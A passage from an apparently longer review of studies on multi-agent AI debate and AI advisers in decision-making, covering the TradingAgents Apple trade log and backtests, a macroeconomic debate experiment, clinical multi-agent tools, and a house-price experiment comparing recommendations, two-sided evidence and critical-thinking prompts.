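In another condition, people had two assistants, one slanted to each side of their own position. Their impression of the help they received then matched how well they did. This arrangement is the closest to debate, and it addresses a practical problem, since people are unlikely to keep using advice they distrust. But it is a milder test than one with a debater who has to defend a falsehood, because an assistant can lean left or right and still describe the evidence accurately.

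### One decision about Apple shares

Investment advisers have long asked colleagues to argue the case against a purchase. In *TradingAgents*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a simulated trading firm in which language models do this. Their published log of a decision about Apple on 19 November 2024 shows how the system's parts work together.

Four analysts first wrote reports. The technical analyst studied price patterns and found an upward trend with a risk of a correction. The news analyst described tension between the United States and China and Apple's plans for a smart-home device. The social media analyst found no relevant Reddit posts but mostly positive sentiment elsewhere. The fundamentals analyst reported a gross margin of 46% and a share price nearly 38 times annual earnings per share, and noted that insiders had been selling shares.

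Two researchers then debated the reports. The "bull" argued for investing because Apple could sell the new device to its existing customers, the high share price reflected confidence in its growth, and insiders sell for many reasons. The "bear" addressed the same points, arguing that Amazon and Google had been selling smart-home devices for years, the high share price left no room for disappointment, and insiders' sales might show that they thought so too.

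In the system's design, a facilitator reads this debate and records which side won, and a trader then proposes a trade. Three risk agents discuss the proposal. In the Apple case, the aggressive agent argued for acting on the rising price, the conservative one argued for waiting for a better moment, and the neutral one suggested buying gradually and setting a price at which to sell if the shares fell. The fund manager read the arguments and decided to buy.

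The bull and the bear drew on the same reports and hardly disagreed about facts. They differed over how much weight each point deserved, which the manager could not settle by looking something up. In the 2018 proposal, a debate is supposed to narrow to a claim that the judge can check, but this debate stayed broad to the end.

Opposing advisers who receive the same faulty report may argue about what it means without checking it. In this case, neither side questioned the reports, although at least one figure in them needed checking. The technical analyst said that Apple's relative strength index had reached 100 on 5 November, which it took as a sign that the shares were "overbought", meaning that they had risen fast enough to be due for a fall. The index compares recent rises with recent falls, usually over 14 trading days. But the price data in the log start on 4 November, so the reading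 of 100 seems to rest on a single day's change, and any rise would have produced it. The aggressive agent treated the overbought signals as a sign of momentum, while the conservative agent treated them as a warning.

The manager's explanation is also hard to trace to the debate. One of its reasons for buying was that Apple's partnerships and supply-chain management reduced the risks abroad, but the published speeches mention the supply chain only as a weakness. The point may have come from the trader's plan, but a reader cannot tell from the explanation which arguments led to the decision. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer one remedy in *ARGORA*. Their system turns a discussion into a map of arguments with numerical strengths, removes one argument at a time and recalculates the result. If removing the argument about China reverses the decision, the decision depended on it. They left open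 whether such explanations help people.

### Three months of trading

Xiao and colleagues tested TradingAgents on past prices from 1 January to 29 March 2024. They gave results for three stocks, alongside simple trading rules and a strategy of buying the shares and holding them:

| Stock | Buy and hold | Best trading rule | TradingAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.2% | 2.1% | 26.6% |
| Google | 7.8% | 6.2% | 24.4% |
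| Amazon | 17.1% | 11.0% | 23.2% |

This historical result from 2024 models was weak even for its time, because three large technology companies over one quarter provide very little evidence about trading skill. Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by how much returns vary. Xiao and colleagues describe a ratio above 3 as excellent, and their system's ratios ranged from 5.6 to 8.2. They checked the calculations and attributed the high ratios to the system having few losing spells that quarter. Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives Apple's annualised return as 30.5%, but a gain of 26.6% in one quarter comes to about 157% a year by the paper's own formula.

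Xiao and colleagues conclude that debate among specialised agents significantly improves trading. Their experiment can't show this, because they never ran their system, TradingAgents, without the debate. The trading rules they compared it with used only prices, while TradingAgents also had news, company accounts and social media. A single model with the same information might have done as well.

Such gaps are common in this field. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 185 studies and found 80 that tested a system's trades in a real or simulated market. Only 47 of the 80 stated what trading would have cost, and only 50 clearly kept the test period separate from earlier data. A convincing test of debate would also run the same system with and without the debate, and let the version without it use the saved computing for something else, such as more independent analysts.

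### Whether the debate step earned anything

*Macro Economists in the Machine* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the best-controlled test so far, gave every strategy the same information. Each week from October 2023 to February 2026, GPT-4o-mini used seven economic indicators, such as inflation expectations and unemployment, to decide which of 15 funds to favour, most of which track commodities such as gold, oil or wheat. A "hawkish" agent gave more weight to inflation, and a "dovish" one gave more to jobs and growth. Each agent rated every fund from −2 to +2, and a common formula turned the ratings into a portfolio. A rating of +2 raised a fund's usual share by half, and −2 halved it, before limits on risk and trading were applied.

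The debate strategy began with these two sets of ratings. If they differed by no more than 0.15 on average, the program merged them. Otherwise, each agent read the other's ratings and reasons and could revise its own, for up to two rounds. The program then averaged the results.

| Strategy | Annual return | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish agent | 7.74% | 0.571 |
| Dovish agent | 7.61% | 0.561 |
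| Debate | 7.69% | 0.567 |
| Fixed rule, no language model | 7.11% | 0.526 |
| No use of the indicators | 6.68% | 0.521 |

The debate did slightly worse than the hawkish agent alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.77). It scored 0.001 above the average of the two agents. Even this small gain may not come from the discussion, since a portfolio that mixes two strategies often has a slightly better ratio than the two have on average. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have needed to compare the debate with a portfolio based on the average of the agents' original ratings. They conclude that the debate was valuable because it removed the need to know in advance which outlook would suit the period, but averaging would also do this.

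Debate had little room to affect the results in this experiment, because the two agents often disagreed only modestly, they saw the same numbers, and the formula limited how far any opinion could move the portfolio. The sample also covers only one interest-rate cycle. The experiment is fair evidence that discussion adds little when advisers differ only in outlook, but it didn't test advisers who had found different facts.

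Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, gave their agents richer material, including company filings, news and earnings calls, in 35 historical scenarios, each lasting a quarter. The agents had specialities such as valuation or risk. When three agents were prompted to reason causally and worked separately, the average of their portfolios had a mean Sharpe ratio of 1.07. Adding a round of criticism, revision and a final judgement made the portfolios less volatile, partly because they held more cash, but tended to lower returns and the Sharpe ratio. Across all the experiments, the debate portfolios beat an equal split among the available stocks only 33% of the time.

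Huang and colleagues blame the agents' tendency to give up their own positions and drift towards the same portfolio, much as forecasting models do when they discuss shared evidence. A version that kept the agents' portfolios different had a Sharpe ratio 0.14 higher (*p* = 0.028). Other interventions, which demanded stronger causal reasoning, brought no financial gain, so the one positive result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

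They also had GPT-5 score the agents' reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal claims. More detailed prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84, but across 210 runs the score had almost no correlation with returns (0.03) or with the Sharpe ratio (0.07). An investor who picked the better-argued portfolio would therefore have gained little, though a single quarter's returns depend so heavily on luck that the test could have missed a weak relationship.

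### Clinicians as the deciders

No controlled study appears to have measured whether clinicians make more accurate decisions after AI advisers argue opposing sides of a case. In one such system, described in *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), an "Angel" agent argues for a doubtful diagnosis and a "Devil" agent argues against it, but a model rather than a clinician gives the verdict. The benefit of a single AI assistant is also uncertain. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources.

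The nearest study used cooperative agents. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) had separate agents assess a patient's everyday data, such as phone use, sleep and movement, for signs of depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems before combining their views. Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared the combined assessment with a single agent's report. They rated the combined assessment higher for showing alternative interpretations and for giving them grounds to challenge the system, but not clearly higher for helping them decide what to do at the next appointment.

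These are opinions about the tool, and Koh and colleagues did not test whether the clinicians' own judgements improved. The system's predictions were somewhat better than the single agent's, with a balanced accuracy (the average across outcome classes) of 0.673 compared with 0.639. Assuming that each patient would stay the same scored 0.672, but that assumption can never predict a deterioration, whereas the system correctly predicted 40% of deteriorations.

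Clinicians also have little time to read a debate. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Within the MDT Room* that a long log of agents' discussions gives clinicians limited help in inspecting the reasoning or intervening. They replaced the log with a workspace where clinicians can do both.

### An adviser that criticises the user's own reasoning

Two opposing advisers present the best case for each option, but neither knows why the user leans one way. A single adviser could start from the user's reasons and look for weaknesses in them. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) compares this approach with two-sided evidence in an experiment with 402 people.

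The participants predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on eight features such as living area, age and kitchen quality. A statistical model trained on past sales provided the advice. One group had no help, and a second saw the model's prediction, its confidence and the features behind the prediction. A third saw evidence for and against each of the three price bands, with no recommendation. The fourth used the new method, AI-Assisted Critical Thinking.

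In this method, the user first makes a prediction, selects the features that support it and states a confidence level. The model then calculates how likely the prediction is given only those features, and repeats the calculation with one feature added or removed. Suppose someone predicts that a house is in the "high" price band because it has a large living area and a good kitchen, and the model gives that a 70% chance. Adding the age of the house lowers the chance to 55%. The system prompts the user to say how the age would affect their own confidence before it shows the model's estimate and the pattern in past sales. It also shows features that weaken the user's case and the strongest argument for a different price band, but never the model's own prediction.

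People who saw the recommendation or the two-sided evidence were significantly more accurate than those without help. The accuracy of people who used the critical-thinking method did not differ significantly from that of any other group.

The critical-thinking group disagreed with the model more often than the recommendation group did, both when the model was wrong and when it was right. When the model was wrong, 67% of the answers in the recommendation group agreed with it, compared with 54% in the critical-thinking group. When the model was right, the recommendation group gave a different answer 20% of the time and the critical-thinking group 28%. The model was right on eight of the ten houses for which people had advice. Over those ten houses, each person in the critical-thinking group therefore agreed with about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions on average, but rejected about 0.63 more correct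 ones. If these rates stayed the same, the critical-thinking method would produce more correct answers only with a model that was wrong more than about 38% of the time, even if every mistake avoided became a correct answer.

Two-sided evidence seems the better choice for this task. It improved accuracy without giving people a recommendation to copy, and they found it less effort than the critical-thinking method. They were also more willing to change their minds, switching to the model's hidden prediction 39% of the time when their first answer differed from it, compared with 24% in the critical-thinking group. But the experiment did not have two advisers answering each other, and the evidence came from a model with no stake in the outcome. A list of features for and against a price is much easier to trust than two speeches when one of them defends a falsehood.

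The critical-thinking method might work better for experienced users. It clearly reduced agreement with the model's mistakes among people who knew the property market fairly well, but made no difference among those who did not. It also requires a model that can put a number on every feature, which is possible for house prices but usually not for disputed news stories. Most people who tried the method would have preferred the model's recommendation (75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer).
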